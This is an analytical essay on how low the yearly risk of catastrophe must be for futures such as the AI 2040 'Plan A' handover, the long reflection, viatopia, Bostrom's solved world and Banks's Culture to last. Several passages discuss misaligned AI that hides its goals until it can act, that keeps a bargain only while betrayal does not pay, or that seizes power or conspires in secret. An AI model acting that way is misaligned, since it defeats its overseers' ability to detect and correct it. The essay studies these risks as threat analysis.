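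Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. This is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance of the deal failing, because he also thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. If half of all deals failed and each failure brought back a race that dangerous, failures alone would cause a catastrophe more than a quarter of the time. Both estimates could be right if a weakened deal still prevented much of the danger, or if the delay made the later race much safer. They may also reflect different people's judgements.

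### Handing over the most dangerous powers

Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the powers that could end civilisation, such as nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten calls this the sovereignty layer. Humans keep the policy layer, so an American president or a Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses.

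"AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that the risk from human conflict will fall after the handover. The AIs could then stop people from breaking a treaty, developing weapons in secret or starting a nuclear war. Thorstad left aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, and the handover is a specific proposal for how it could. It would replace a treaty that might last ten years with AI guardians that elections can't remove and whose support for the agreement doesn't fade.

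For this to work, the AIs have to refuse the first real catastrophic order they receive, although nobody can fully rehearse a coup. They also have to recognise such an order when a leader disguises it as self-defence. People who want the weapons back must be unable to retrain or replace the AIs. Every country with weapons that could end civilisation has to take part, and the AIs' successors must be equally reliable.

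That last requirement could determine how long the resulting world survives. Suppose human conflict has a 0.1% chance of ending that world each year, and the AIs prevent 99% of this risk. The remaining 0.001% a year would give the world a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Now suppose engineers replace the guardian AIs every ten years, and one replacement in 1,000 has a fatal flaw that nobody notices. This adds a risk of 0.01% a year, ten times the remaining risk from human conflict, and lowers the world's chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 90%.

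### What the handover would leave in place

Undetected misalignment would be most dangerous at the handover. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise they are wrong and hide them until it no longer had to. Guarded data centres offer some protection against such an AI during the pause, but after the handover it would control the weapons. Mutually Assured Compute Destruction would not help, because it reverses the growth in computing power, not the transfer of authority.

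Zvi reports that Nate Soares, who advocates a full shutdown, doubts the research would succeed. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. If he is right, adding more researchers of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would share the mistake. He thinks an honest assessment would probably conclude that modern methods can't safely produce superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that convinces leaders to switch to Plan S.

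This is mostly a transition risk, which the world faces once. If Kokotajlo's 15% covers it, the plan has an 85% chance of leading to a good world. With a hazard rate of 0.01% a year after that, the chance of reaching a good world that then lasts 1,000 years would be about 77%.

The timing of the handover affects how much people can check beforehand. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* examines a supplement on this question for a world with much less time than Plan A provides. The supplement proposes handing over to the least capable AIs that could automate AI research and continue the technical safety work. The distillation calls the explanation for stopping at this level "pretty fuzzy". Weaker AIs should be easier to check, but they would then be responsible for aligning much stronger ones. A small error at the handover could grow with each generation of AIs.

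Several companies and countries would build the guardians, so the guardians might catch one another's faults. Total Research Transparency weakens this protection, because developers who can all see the best method will tend to adopt it. A flaw in that method could then affect every guardian (a common-cause failure).

The AIs may also receive conflicting instructions. Astral Codex Ten expects countries to instill their own values in AIs, or let companies and individuals choose, and expects the AIs to settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". If people can't follow the bargaining, they can't tell whether it was fair, and the losers may want to overturn the result.

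The line between the two layers of government would also be hard to draw. A president who postpones an election during an emergency might be protecting the country or beginning a coup. If the AIs decide which it is, they have much more political power than the division suggests, but if the president decides, the safeguard won't stop a president who is beginning a coup.

In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He thinks superintelligence needs a higher standard of proof than the handover, and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan during its development, would also prefer a slower transfer, and Zvi reports that the authors agree.

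Waiting would be much less risky after a successful handover. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the world would have a 94% chance of surviving the 60 years to 2100. A treaty with a 6.7% yearly chance of collapse would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. So there is a good case for handing over limited powers first and taking the second step slowly, provided the first step went well.

### Permanent property among the stars

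In the epilogue, superintelligences help human governments plan humanity's future in space. *AI 2040* keeps this out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. It proposes giving everyone a tradable claim on distant resources. Some people then buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of much of the universe. The poorest are still rich by the standards of 2026, and universal rights forbid slavery and torture. A supplement suggests putting a guardian AI on every space probe to enforce the property rights, an idea that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops further.

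These promises require a very long-lived order. The supplement considers distributing a tenth of the resources at once, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. To have a 90% chance of distributing the third share, the order needs a hazard rate of at most about 0.01% a year. A claim to the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, is meaningful only if the system of ownership lasts at least 2.5 million years. For the same 90% chance, that requires a rate below one in 24 million a year. AI 2040: Plan A gives reasons why aligned AIs would prevent war, but a rate this low needs a much stronger argument.

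*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive superintelligence, and attributes that idea to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". People today own things because courts and police recognise their claims. After the handover, ownership would depend on AIs that could disregard it, so the epilogue's property rights are only as secure as the AIs' alignment.

Another critic accepts that the rights would last and objects to them for that reason. He thinks there is at least a 95% chance that the real future will be worse than Plan A, but he doesn't want people to treat permanent inequality as acceptable. He worries more about lifespans than luxury, because he thinks energy and computing power would determine how long someone could live. A person with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. He compares the tradable claims to the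 vouchers for state companies that ordinary Russians received after the fall of the Soviet Union. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the wealth.

The critic suggests banning the sale of shares, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can correct early mistakes. A ban would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but some voluntary sales are already forbidden, such as selling oneself into slavery. Leaving space unallocated would also make the settlement less vulnerable to a single bad decision, although each new round of allocation would give people something to fight over.

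A reader who also rejects the epilogue's arrangement argued that extreme inequality would grow beyond its original level, and the critic agreed that it could. The rich could use their property to change the laws in their favour, or just take more from the poor. The reader thinks only a society that stays fairly equal can keep the commitment to prevent this.

Plan A applies a version of this argument to countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years and could crush its rival, so the scenario's governments limit growth. The epilogue doesn't similarly limit what individuals can own. Its guardians might prevent outright theft, but the owners of most of the universe could still gain control of whoever interprets the rules. If that gave a few people permanent power over everyone else,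 it would be an ending event even if no one had broken the law.

### The earlier bargain with a misaligned AI

The same group's previous scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), was a forecast with two endings. The race ending leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, people reset the most advanced American AI at a crucial moment and build safer systems, but peace with China depends on a bargain with a misaligned Chinese AI. Zvi compares this ending to a desperate last throw, which the group included to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

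A misaligned AI might keep such a bargain for a long time, but only while war would leave it worse off than peace, so humanity's side would have to remain strong enough to punish a betrayal. Suppose a good opportunity for betrayal arose once a century and the AI took one in ten of them. The hazard rate would be 0.1% a year, and the world would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

In Plan A, people also prepare to bargain with any AI that escapes, but only as a fallback. They postpone the handover until they have strong evidence that the AIs share their aims. If people are right about this, their AI guardians won't want to betray them, and safety no longer depends on a balance of power. In the slowdown ending, people have no such assurance. An AI that doesn't age could behave perfectly for 300 years because it was waiting for a better opportunity, so its good record would be very weak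 evidence of what it would do next.

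## Futures that take security as given: the long reflection, viatopia and Bostrom's solved world

Scott Alexander would let people postpone superintelligence until 2100 if their AIs asked for more time. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend centuries or millennia working out what is worth doing. It would put off anything it couldn't undo, such as settling other galaxies, until it was reasonably sure of the answer.

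MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal called viatopia, and Nick Bostrom has written a book about life in a world with no practical problems left. All three authors start from a world that is already safe. How much safety they assume depends mainly on how long that world has to last.

### How long the reflection would take

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then carry out the long reflection, and only then try to achieve its full potential. The main reason to wait is that people have often been confident and badly wrong about morality. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as abominable, and a civilisation that spread to other stars too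 early could take those mistakes with it.

MacAskill imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, after existential risk has fallen to "basically zero". Meanwhile, they would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge and more empathy. AIs could offer arguments, but people would make the final judgements. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. If people still disagreed at the end, they might compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

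Suggested lengths for the long reflection vary enormously. The 10,000-year figure in the table comes from MacAskill's interviews, and the others come from *Long reflection*, an article in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, which also cites the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The implied hazard rates again assume a 90% chance of lasting the whole period. The last column gives the result if "basically zero" means a risk of one in 100,000 a year.

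| Suggested length | Who suggested it | Years used here | Implied hazard rate | Chance of finishing at 1 in 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Centuries (or more)" | Ord | 300 | 1 in 2,800 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill | 10,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 90% |
| "Perhaps tens of thousands of years" | Global Priorities Institute | 30,000 | 1 in 285,000 | 74% |
| Perhaps a million years | MacAskill | 1,000,000 | 1 in 9.5 million | 0.005% |

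A yearly risk of one in 100,000 is close enough to zero for Ord's few centuries, but over a million years it makes failure almost certain. Even natural disasters matter over that span. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of the genus *Homo* to derive a tentative upper limit of one in 870,000 on the yearly chance of natural extinction. At that rate, natural extinction alone would cut the chance of surviving the million years to 32%. The true rate may be much lower, and an advanced society could presumably deflect asteroids.

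MacAskill mentioned both figures loosely in conversation, so they are better read as illustrations than as plans. He argues for such long periods on the grounds that humanity might survive for billions of years, so spending 10,000 years on reflection would be like spending a few minutes choosing a career. The comparison is fair as far as time goes, but it leaves out risk. Suppose the hazard rate during the reflection is 0.01% a year, and settling other stars would remove the danger. Each century of waiting then reduces the expected future by about 1%, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the eventual choice by more than that. The first century might easily do so, but by the ninetieth the improvement might be too small.

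Ord's shorter version avoids much of this drawback. He thinks people need only be confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step, and don't have to finish moral philosophy first. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. He compares this period to the Renaissance because its intellectual projects took several centuries.

The long reflection rules out risk by stipulation, because it can't begin until the world is secure. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, thinks some people rely on it too much when they argue that preventing extinction is enough for now because wiser descendants can sort out everything else. Gloor replies that if careful and compassionate people control the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided. He worries more about futures that go wrong by accident and never reach a reflection.

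### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one form it could take. He compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life, or to high ground for lost travellers who need to see where they are.

Viatopia is a compromise between two older ideas, utopianism and protopianism. Utopians try to design an ideal society, and MacAskill thinks their record shows that later generations will probably find any such design abhorrent. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this would fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and people would need a way to prioritize them. For example, they would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing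 it down to make it safer.

MacAskill adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, an ability to avoid war, and "very low levels of catastrophic risk". He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. The structures that provide all this should also be hard to overturn.

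The list is provisional, and MacAskill leaves the concrete details to later essays. He doesn't say how low "very low" is or how long viatopia would last, so viatopia has no implied hazard rate. A society that found its direction within 50 years could tolerate a risk of about 0.2% a year, while one that needed 10,000 years would have to be 200 times safer to face the same total risk. His list is useful for deciding what to work on, but a world with every item on it could still be far too dangerous to stay in for long.

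### Agreements that expire

MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable without making early decisions permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them, perhaps every 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and replaced them with definitive ones nine years later.

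Expiry is harder to reconcile with protection against catastrophe. A treaty that must be renewed every 20 years needs 50 renewals to last 1,000 years. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing, the treaty has only a 61% chance of lasting that long without a gap. To raise this to 90%, the chance of failure at each renewal would have to be about one in 475.

A lapse in a treaty isn't necessarily an ending event, because countries might negotiate a new treaty before anything terrible happened. If one lapse in ten leads to permanent disaster, a renewable treaty has a 95% chance of avoiding such a disaster for 1,000 years. A permanent treaty with a 5% chance of containing a flaw that amounted to lasting tyranny would do no better, even if it never failed in any other way. Over 10,000 years, though, the renewable treaty's chance falls to 61%, while the permanent treaty's stays at 95%.

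These numbers are invented, but they suggest that expiry dates make most sense early on, when people are most likely to write serious mistakes into an agreement. MacAskill recommends them particularly for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide, such as rights for AIs and the use of resources in space. Protection against engineered pathogens is different, because people already know they will want it in 20 years. Intelsat's history is also better evidence for a temporary first agreement than for endless renewal, since its members soon moved to a lasting one.

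A review that keeps the old rules in force until people agree on new ones would prevent a gap. But anyone who benefited from the old rules could then block a replacement, and the temporary arrangement might never end. MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. In a world of fast AIs, this might force renewals every few months, which would give a safety treaty far more chances to fail.

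### Deciding before the reflection

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity can't postpone its largest decisions until it is safe, because becoming safe requires making some of them. To end the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is the kind of question the long reflection is meant to answer. MacAskill also imagines that people might enhance their intelligence before the reflection, but that would partly settle what humans should become.

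Such early decisions could distort the reflection. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker suggests that philosophers in a long reflection might be just as blind to the faults of whatever made their society possible. If a world government had ended war by brutal means, people who owed their safety to it would struggle to judge it fairly.

The reflection would also be difficult to sustain. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of the people in them would give up opportunities for the sake of descendants they would never meet. The first group to break the agreement might gain control of much of the galaxy. Stocker argues that once everyone knows this, everyone expects someone to defect, which makes defecting first even more tempting. He concludes that the reflection would have no chance of being completed, which is too strong because monitoring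 and penalties could make defection unprofitable. But he expects that only authoritarian institutions could enforce them, and creating those institutions would again settle a major question in advance.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks even more control would be necessary. In writing excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are practically impossible to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters such as nuclear war. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

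A reflection that never ended would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition if it permanently kept humanity from achieving its potential. Near-zero existential risk therefore requires preventing this outcome as well as safety from war and disease. Even in a world free of war and disease, if the reflection had a 1% chance each century of becoming a permanent regime, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years would be 63%.

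### Ways out of the circle

Ord's milder version addresses part of Hanson's criticism, because it forbids only major irreversible steps and lets everything else continue. Languages, religions and attitudes would still drift, so some options would close, but a few centuries of drift might be acceptable if the alternative were a world government that controlled them. One reader replied to Hanson that most of history before the Industrial Revolution was static, so people might cope well with little change. That would make the reflection easier to sustain, but also Hanson's endless regime more plausible.

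Another reply is that people can make a protection hard to remove without making it permanent. Ord suggests constitutions as a model, since they allow amendments but make them difficult. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction between entrenchment and lock-in. A rule against permanent rules would contradict itself if it were permanent, but not if a large majority could change it. The survey acknowledges that a rule becomes practically permanent if it is hard enough to change. However, the easier a protection is to amend, the more likely it is that some generation will remove it by mistake.

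MacAskill accepts in *What We Owe the Future* that people may have to lock something in. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, he argues that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". This concedes the objection but limits how much gets locked in. An agreement not to build engineered pathogens settles one question and leaves almost every other question about the good life open, while a world government with power over education would settle far more. People who have to choose protections before the reflection can still prefer narrow ones like the pathogen agreement.

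Stocker's own best counterargument is that AI might make the reflection short. He cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. Such a computer could repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. If the answers depend only on computing power, nobody needs to keep the world unchanged for 10,000 years to find them.

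A shorter reflection also needs less safety beforehand, which weakens the circle. At a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, a 50-year reflection has a 90% chance of finishing. In the earlier example based on the nuclear experts' forecasts, the hazard from nuclear war was about 0.025% a year, which gives almost a 99% chance of getting through 50 years. A world with only that danger could start reflecting without first creating a world government. A world that also faced dangers from AI and engineered pathogens would need protection from them, but perhaps not for millennia.

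Stocker replies that people would have to build the computer first, and could make terrible mistakes while doing so. MacAskill wants people to make the final judgements, which also limits how short the reflection can be. AIs might produce an answer in a day, but ordinary people could need decades to understand and argue about it. Decades still seem much more achievable than 10,000 years. Stocker also doubts that there is any answer to find, because some good values may be impossible to combine, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. A society that expected to reach a compromise instead of a single truth would have less reason to wait long.

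### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dealt with how advanced AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024), he supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Machines do every practical task better than people, so human effort is no longer useful, a condition he calls post-instrumentality. People can also redesign their bodies and minds. Bostrom asks what could still make their lives worth living, and his suggestions include pleasure, rich experience, activities people value for their own sake, and goals they set themselves.

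The solved world combines advanced technology with good government. Bostrom calls this level of technology "technological maturity", which *Quotes about the long reflection* defines as economic productivity and "control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Technological maturity alone would not make a world safe, because two rival powers that had reached it could still fail to cooperate and destroy each other. So Bostrom has to assume that the world avoids failures of coordination as well as accidents with AI.

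Bostrom's solved world is a legitimate thought experiment. Asking what people would live for if they had solved all their practical problems requires assuming that they have solved them, and objecting that there would still be wars doesn't address that question. Bostrom presents safe development and good government as suppositions, so readers have no reason to take the book as a prediction that either will happen. It would be a poor forecast, because he gives no mechanism that would keep the world solved.

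But the assumption does affect his answer. If a small risk of catastrophe remained and people could help reduce it, they would still have useful work. The permanent human evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would have a purpose that nobody in a solved world can have. A society that relies on human vigilance for its safety therefore can't be fully post-instrumental. Anyone who treats the solved world as a goal, rather than a philosophical device, has to defend leaving all of its protection to machines.

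Bostrom asks whether very long lives would become dull, but such lives would also require a very safe world. Even if medicine had abolished ageing and disease, a person would have a 90% chance of living 10,000 years only if the world's hazard rate were below about one in 95,000 a year, and individual accidents would reduce the chance further.

### What five kinds of vision need

The 2026 survey places the long reflection and viatopia among other hopeful ideas about life after AGI. It sorts these ideas into five overlapping clusters, which people could combine, and lists the assumptions and unsolved problems of each. The table gives the conditions that matter most for stability.

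| Cluster | The good future | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Great wealth and cheap bargaining make cooperation more attractive than conflict | Power stays widely shared, attack stays costly, and people care more about what they have than about outdoing others |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by different values, and anyone can leave | Somebody can enforce the right to leave, even against very powerful AIs |
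| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open while they work out what to aim for, as in viatopia | Institutions that protect those options don't become permanent themselves |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from AIs that could take everything | The AIs always have a reason to keep the deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AIs work out what people would want on reflection and help bring it about | The AIs don't distort those wishes, and people can detect a failure |

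*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concludes that such visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". Most of them describe a stable arrangement but not how people could reach it while AI is advancing quickly and the distribution of power is unsettled. The author worries about a "last scramble", in which countries or companies seize what they can before abundance gives them a reason to cooperate. This omission matters even to someone interested only in the centuries afterwards, because if one company gained overwhelming power during the transition, liberal pluralism would never begin, however stable it might have been.

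A good account of the transition still wouldn't show that a world could last, because the conditions in the table have to hold every year. Abundance, for example, does little to satisfy an actor who wants unlimited resources or status. Suppose one such actor becomes dangerous each century, and the rest of the world stops 99% of them. The hazard rate is then 0.01% a year, which gives the world a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000.

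Liberal pluralism depends on an enforcer that nobody can escape. The right to leave a community is worth little unless some higher authority can overrule that community's leaders. People can't have the same right to leave that authority. If a tyrant captured it, every community could lose its freedom at once. Their diversity, which looks like this world's main protection, would not prevent such a common-cause failure.

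A cosmic bargain has to last longest, since the AIs could break it at any time while humanity exists. The survey's author also points out that if people could read an AI's mind well enough to know it would keep its word, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values, and wouldn't need the bargain.

The author prefers liberal pluralism, mainly because its mistakes are easier to correct than those of a fixed plan for the universe. This also helps long-term safety, because people who can change their institutions can repair weak safeguards and lower the hazard rate over time, whereas a permanent settlement might keep whatever weaknesses it had at the start. But they can also dismantle a safeguard that has worked so well that nobody remembers what it was for.

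## Iain M. Banks's Culture, a fictional utopia thousands of years old

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a world as comfortable as Bostrom's, but he gave it a history, neighbours and wars. In ten books published between 1987 and 2012, he described the Culture, a society of humans and AIs scattered through the galaxy. It has no money, written laws or poverty. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and habitats, and most people live for 350 to 400 years. These humans don't come from Earth, and the stories are set between the 13th and 30th centuries.

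In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) traces the society to seven or eight humanoid species. He writes that some of their ships and space habitats formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago because they needed one another's help to stay independent of governments and companies. The Culture is older in his novel *The Player of Games*, where it has been in space for eleven thousand years, and *Surface Detail* takes place around the year 2970. Ten thousand years is a reasonable round figure for the Culture's age.

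A world needs a hazard rate of at most one in 95,000 a year to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Banks writes that the Culture reached a rough steady state thousands of years ago, which should continue for "thousands of generations". Two thousand generations of 50 years each is 100,000 years, and a 90% chance of lasting that long requires a rate below about one in 950,000 a year. This raises the question of what would keep the risk so low.

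### What protects the Culture

Most of the Culture's 30 trillion people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across, each with room for perhaps 50 billion. Others live on ships or in hollowed-out asteroids, and only a fraction of a percent live on planets. An accident, plague or attack in one place therefore can't reach everyone. The Culture usually builds an Orbital from the comets and asteroids in the same solar system, which also removes the objects most likely to hit it.

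The Culture has no capital for an enemy to capture. It also has little central power for a tyrant to seize, because people vote directly on whatever affects them. Banks describes the levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short". People who want to be emperors can usually do so only in elaborate games.

To guard against permanent collapse, each of the Culture's largest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, carries all of the Culture's knowledge and can make anything the Culture makes. A single surviving ship with a supply of raw material could in principle rebuild the rest.

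Many people also keep stored copies of their minds. According to TV Tropes' *The Culture*, these backups are a routine safety measure, and warships that die in battle can count on being revived. The copies protect individuals from accidents and violence, but they protect the civilisation only if somebody survives who is able and willing to revive them.

The Minds reduce the danger that people will destroy themselves through folly or malice. A passage from the novel *Look to Windward*, quoted by Strange Horizons, suggests that people handed over so much to machines because they didn't trust themselves with "colossal powers". The Minds run nearly everything, whereas the AIs in Plan A control only the powers that could end civilisation. In the novel *Matter*, each Mind writes its own operating system, which is a sensible defence against common-cause failure because a virus that defeats one Mind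 won't necessarily work on the next.

The Culture's agents abroad belong to Contact, whose secret branch, Special Circumstances, carries out its morally dubious operations. These agents push other societies towards the Culture's values, which should leave the Culture with fewer enemies. The galaxy also has occasional outbreaks of machines that endlessly copy themselves, and Banks expects more capable beings to stop these quickly.

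Intervention can also create enemies. In *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly tries to reform the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, and causes a civil war that kills billions of them. A Chelgrian later comes to an Orbital to destroy its Mind in revenge.

Banks also describes ways for the Culture to notice problems in its own society. People can change sex at will, so if society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose it, and everyone could see the imbalance. If large numbers of people spent their lives drugged, this would also show that ordinary life needed improving. These signals could help prevent slow decay but would be little help in a sudden crisis.

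### A war that killed 851 billion

The Culture's worst known disaster is its war with the Idirans, a religious empire that believed it had a duty to bring other species under its god. The Culture Wiki gives the figures from the appendix to Banks's first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The war began in 1327 and lasted 48 years and one month. It killed 851.4 billion beings, including intelligent machines, and destroyed 14,334 Orbitals, 53 planets and large moons, and more than 91 million ships. According to SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*, the appendix nevertheless calls it "a small, short war" because it rarely involved more than about 0.01% of the galaxy's stars.

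The Idiran War killed more than a hundred times as many people as now live on Earth. The Culture had about 18 trillion people at the time, according to *a few statistics on culture* (2017), a fan's tally, so it would have lost less than 5% of its population even if all the dead had been its citizens. Many were Idirans, their slaves or bystanders. The nuclear forecasters of 2022 had to consider a proportionally larger loss, a tenth of humanity.

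Moving people out of danger probably saved a great many lives, judging by the number of Orbitals lost. If each had held its full 50 billion people, the war would have killed about 700 trillion. Even if every death in the war happened on one of these Orbitals, the actual average was fewer than 60 million deaths each. Most of the Orbitals must have been nearly empty when they were destroyed, either because few people had ever lived there or because the residents had left in time.

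The second explanation fits Banks's account of the fighting. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) quotes a passage from the appendix in which the Culture retreats while it builds a fleet, with "almost the entire galaxy to hide in". The Culture could move or abandon its Orbitals, but the Idirans had a religious duty to keep every world they took, so they had to defend more and more fixed targets. According to The Culture Wiki, the war ended when the Minds freed the Idirans' AIs from the limits on their intelligence, and the Idirans could no longer fight without the AIs' consent.

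The result may have been less certain than this suggests. In a newsgroup discussion, Lindgren (2017) points out that the Culture had very limited forces for the first five years, and that a more advanced species, the Homomda, then fought on the Idiran side for about thirty years. He thinks the Idirans could at least have forced a negotiated settlement early on.

Such a settlement would have been a defeat, but probably not an ending event. Heath argues that neither side threatened the other with physical annihilation, but that defeat would have destroyed the beliefs that gave the losers a sense of purpose. Part of the Culture, the Peace faction, had voted against the war and declared itself neutral. It still had millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals centuries later, and might have kept the old way of life going if the majority had lost.

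Frequent disasters and a high hazard rate are therefore different things. Suppose the Culture fought a war this large every 500 years, and one such war in 1,000 permanently destroyed it. Over 10,000 years it would suffer about twenty of these wars and 17 trillion deaths, but its chance of surviving would be 98%. Now suppose a peaceful civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year that its AIs will seize power. It might suffer no disasters at all until they did, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.005%.

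### What one war can say about the rate

As an illustration only, suppose that the Idiran War was the one war in about 10,000 years that could have ended the Culture. That suggests a hazard rate for such wars of roughly 0.01% a year, with a 95% range of about 0.0003% to 0.06%. At the bottom of the range, the chance of at least one such war in that time would be only about 2.5%, and at the top, the chance of no more than one would be about the same.

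The Culture's chance of avoiding another such war for 10,000 years would be about 97% at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest. A war that could end the Culture might not do so. If one in ten did, the central estimate would imply a hazard rate from war of 0.001% a year, which is close to what 10,000 years of survival requires.

However, these numbers are not evidence about how long any society would last, because Banks chose both the wars and the Culture's survival. If he had added two more great wars to the appendix, the estimate would have tripled. A novelist can also choose to follow a path on which the society lasts.

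The critic Alan Jacobs observes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, that Contact appears in all the novels because stories need conflict and Contact is where the conflict is. The books may therefore make the Culture's life look more dangerous than it usually is. But they cover only about 1,700 years of its history, and Banks never tells the story of its founding, which he says was troubled.

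### Strange objects and deviant Minds

The Culture's defences work best against dangers that the Minds understand. In *Excession* (1996), an object appears that is far beyond anything they know how to build or control. Banks calls this kind of threat an Outside Context Problem and compares it to a foreign warship arriving at an island whose people had thought they were masters of their world. Such a problem destroys most civilisations that encounter one.

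The object eventually leaves on its own, so the Culture survives without finding a defence. Spreading out would not have helped much against something that could reach every ship and Orbital. For a real society, the chance of meeting such a threat would be part of the background risk, and it would be almost impossible to estimate.

Some Minds in *Excession* are dangerous too. A group of them conspires to start a war with the Affront, a species whose cruelty horrifies the Culture, and nearly succeeds. Other Minds shun the ship Grey Area, also a Mind, because it breaks a taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission. Banks writes that a small number of AIs turn out to have serious personality problems. The Culture offers them a redesign, a more limited role or a supervised exile.

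This works when a deviant Mind is alone and the others know about it. The conspirators in *Excession* worked together in secret, though they wanted to harm the Affront and not the Culture. A similar conspiracy against the Culture would be much harder to survive.

The number of Minds also matters, as in Sotos's model of many dangerous actors. The Peace faction alone has millions of ships, and each ship able to travel between stars has a Mind. Even with only a million Minds, each one's yearly chance of ending the civilisation would have to be below about one in 95 billion for the Culture to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The other Minds would probably stop most attempts, so an individual Mind could be less reliable than that, but only if the others stayed loyal and alert.

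The Culture might also end voluntarily. In the novels, many old civilisations have "Sublimed", leaving the physical universe for a different kind of existence. If nearly everyone in the Culture chose this, the society would disappear from the galaxy, but it would be odd to call that an ending event, because nobody would have destroyed its people's good life.

### Whether the Minds explain the stability

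Banks argues that nobody could easily conquer the Culture or rule it by force, because a ship or habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient and so can leave if its inhabitants dislike their rulers. A government can destroy such a ship, but then it loses whatever it hoped to gain from it. Banks assumes that rebellions failed before the Culture began, but he thinks the rebels "need only triumph once", while the old powers had to win every time.

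The same reasoning applies to the Culture once it exists. It has to survive every threat, because a single failure could end it. As Banks argues, living in space makes conquest less likely, but it gives little protection against a ship's own Mind, which controls the life support.

Heath argues instead that the Culture succeeds because its way of life spreads best. Machines have solved the practical problems, so societies compete mainly on how attractive they are, and the Culture is very attractive. Contact spreads it further and gives its comfortable citizens a sense of purpose. This may explain why the Culture grows and why it refused to surrender to the Idirans, but not why the Minds stay benevolent, which Heath takes as part of the setting.

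One reader of Heath's essay thinks the Culture would be unstable even with good Minds. If its way of life leads most people to have few children, groups that reject it and have large families will eventually outnumber everyone else. A group of a million people that grew by 1% a year would reach 18 trillion in less than 1,700 years. Another reader replies that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' values, and many might prefer the Culture's. That is reasonable, but 10,000 years is long enough for even a rare group whose children did keep its values to become a majority.

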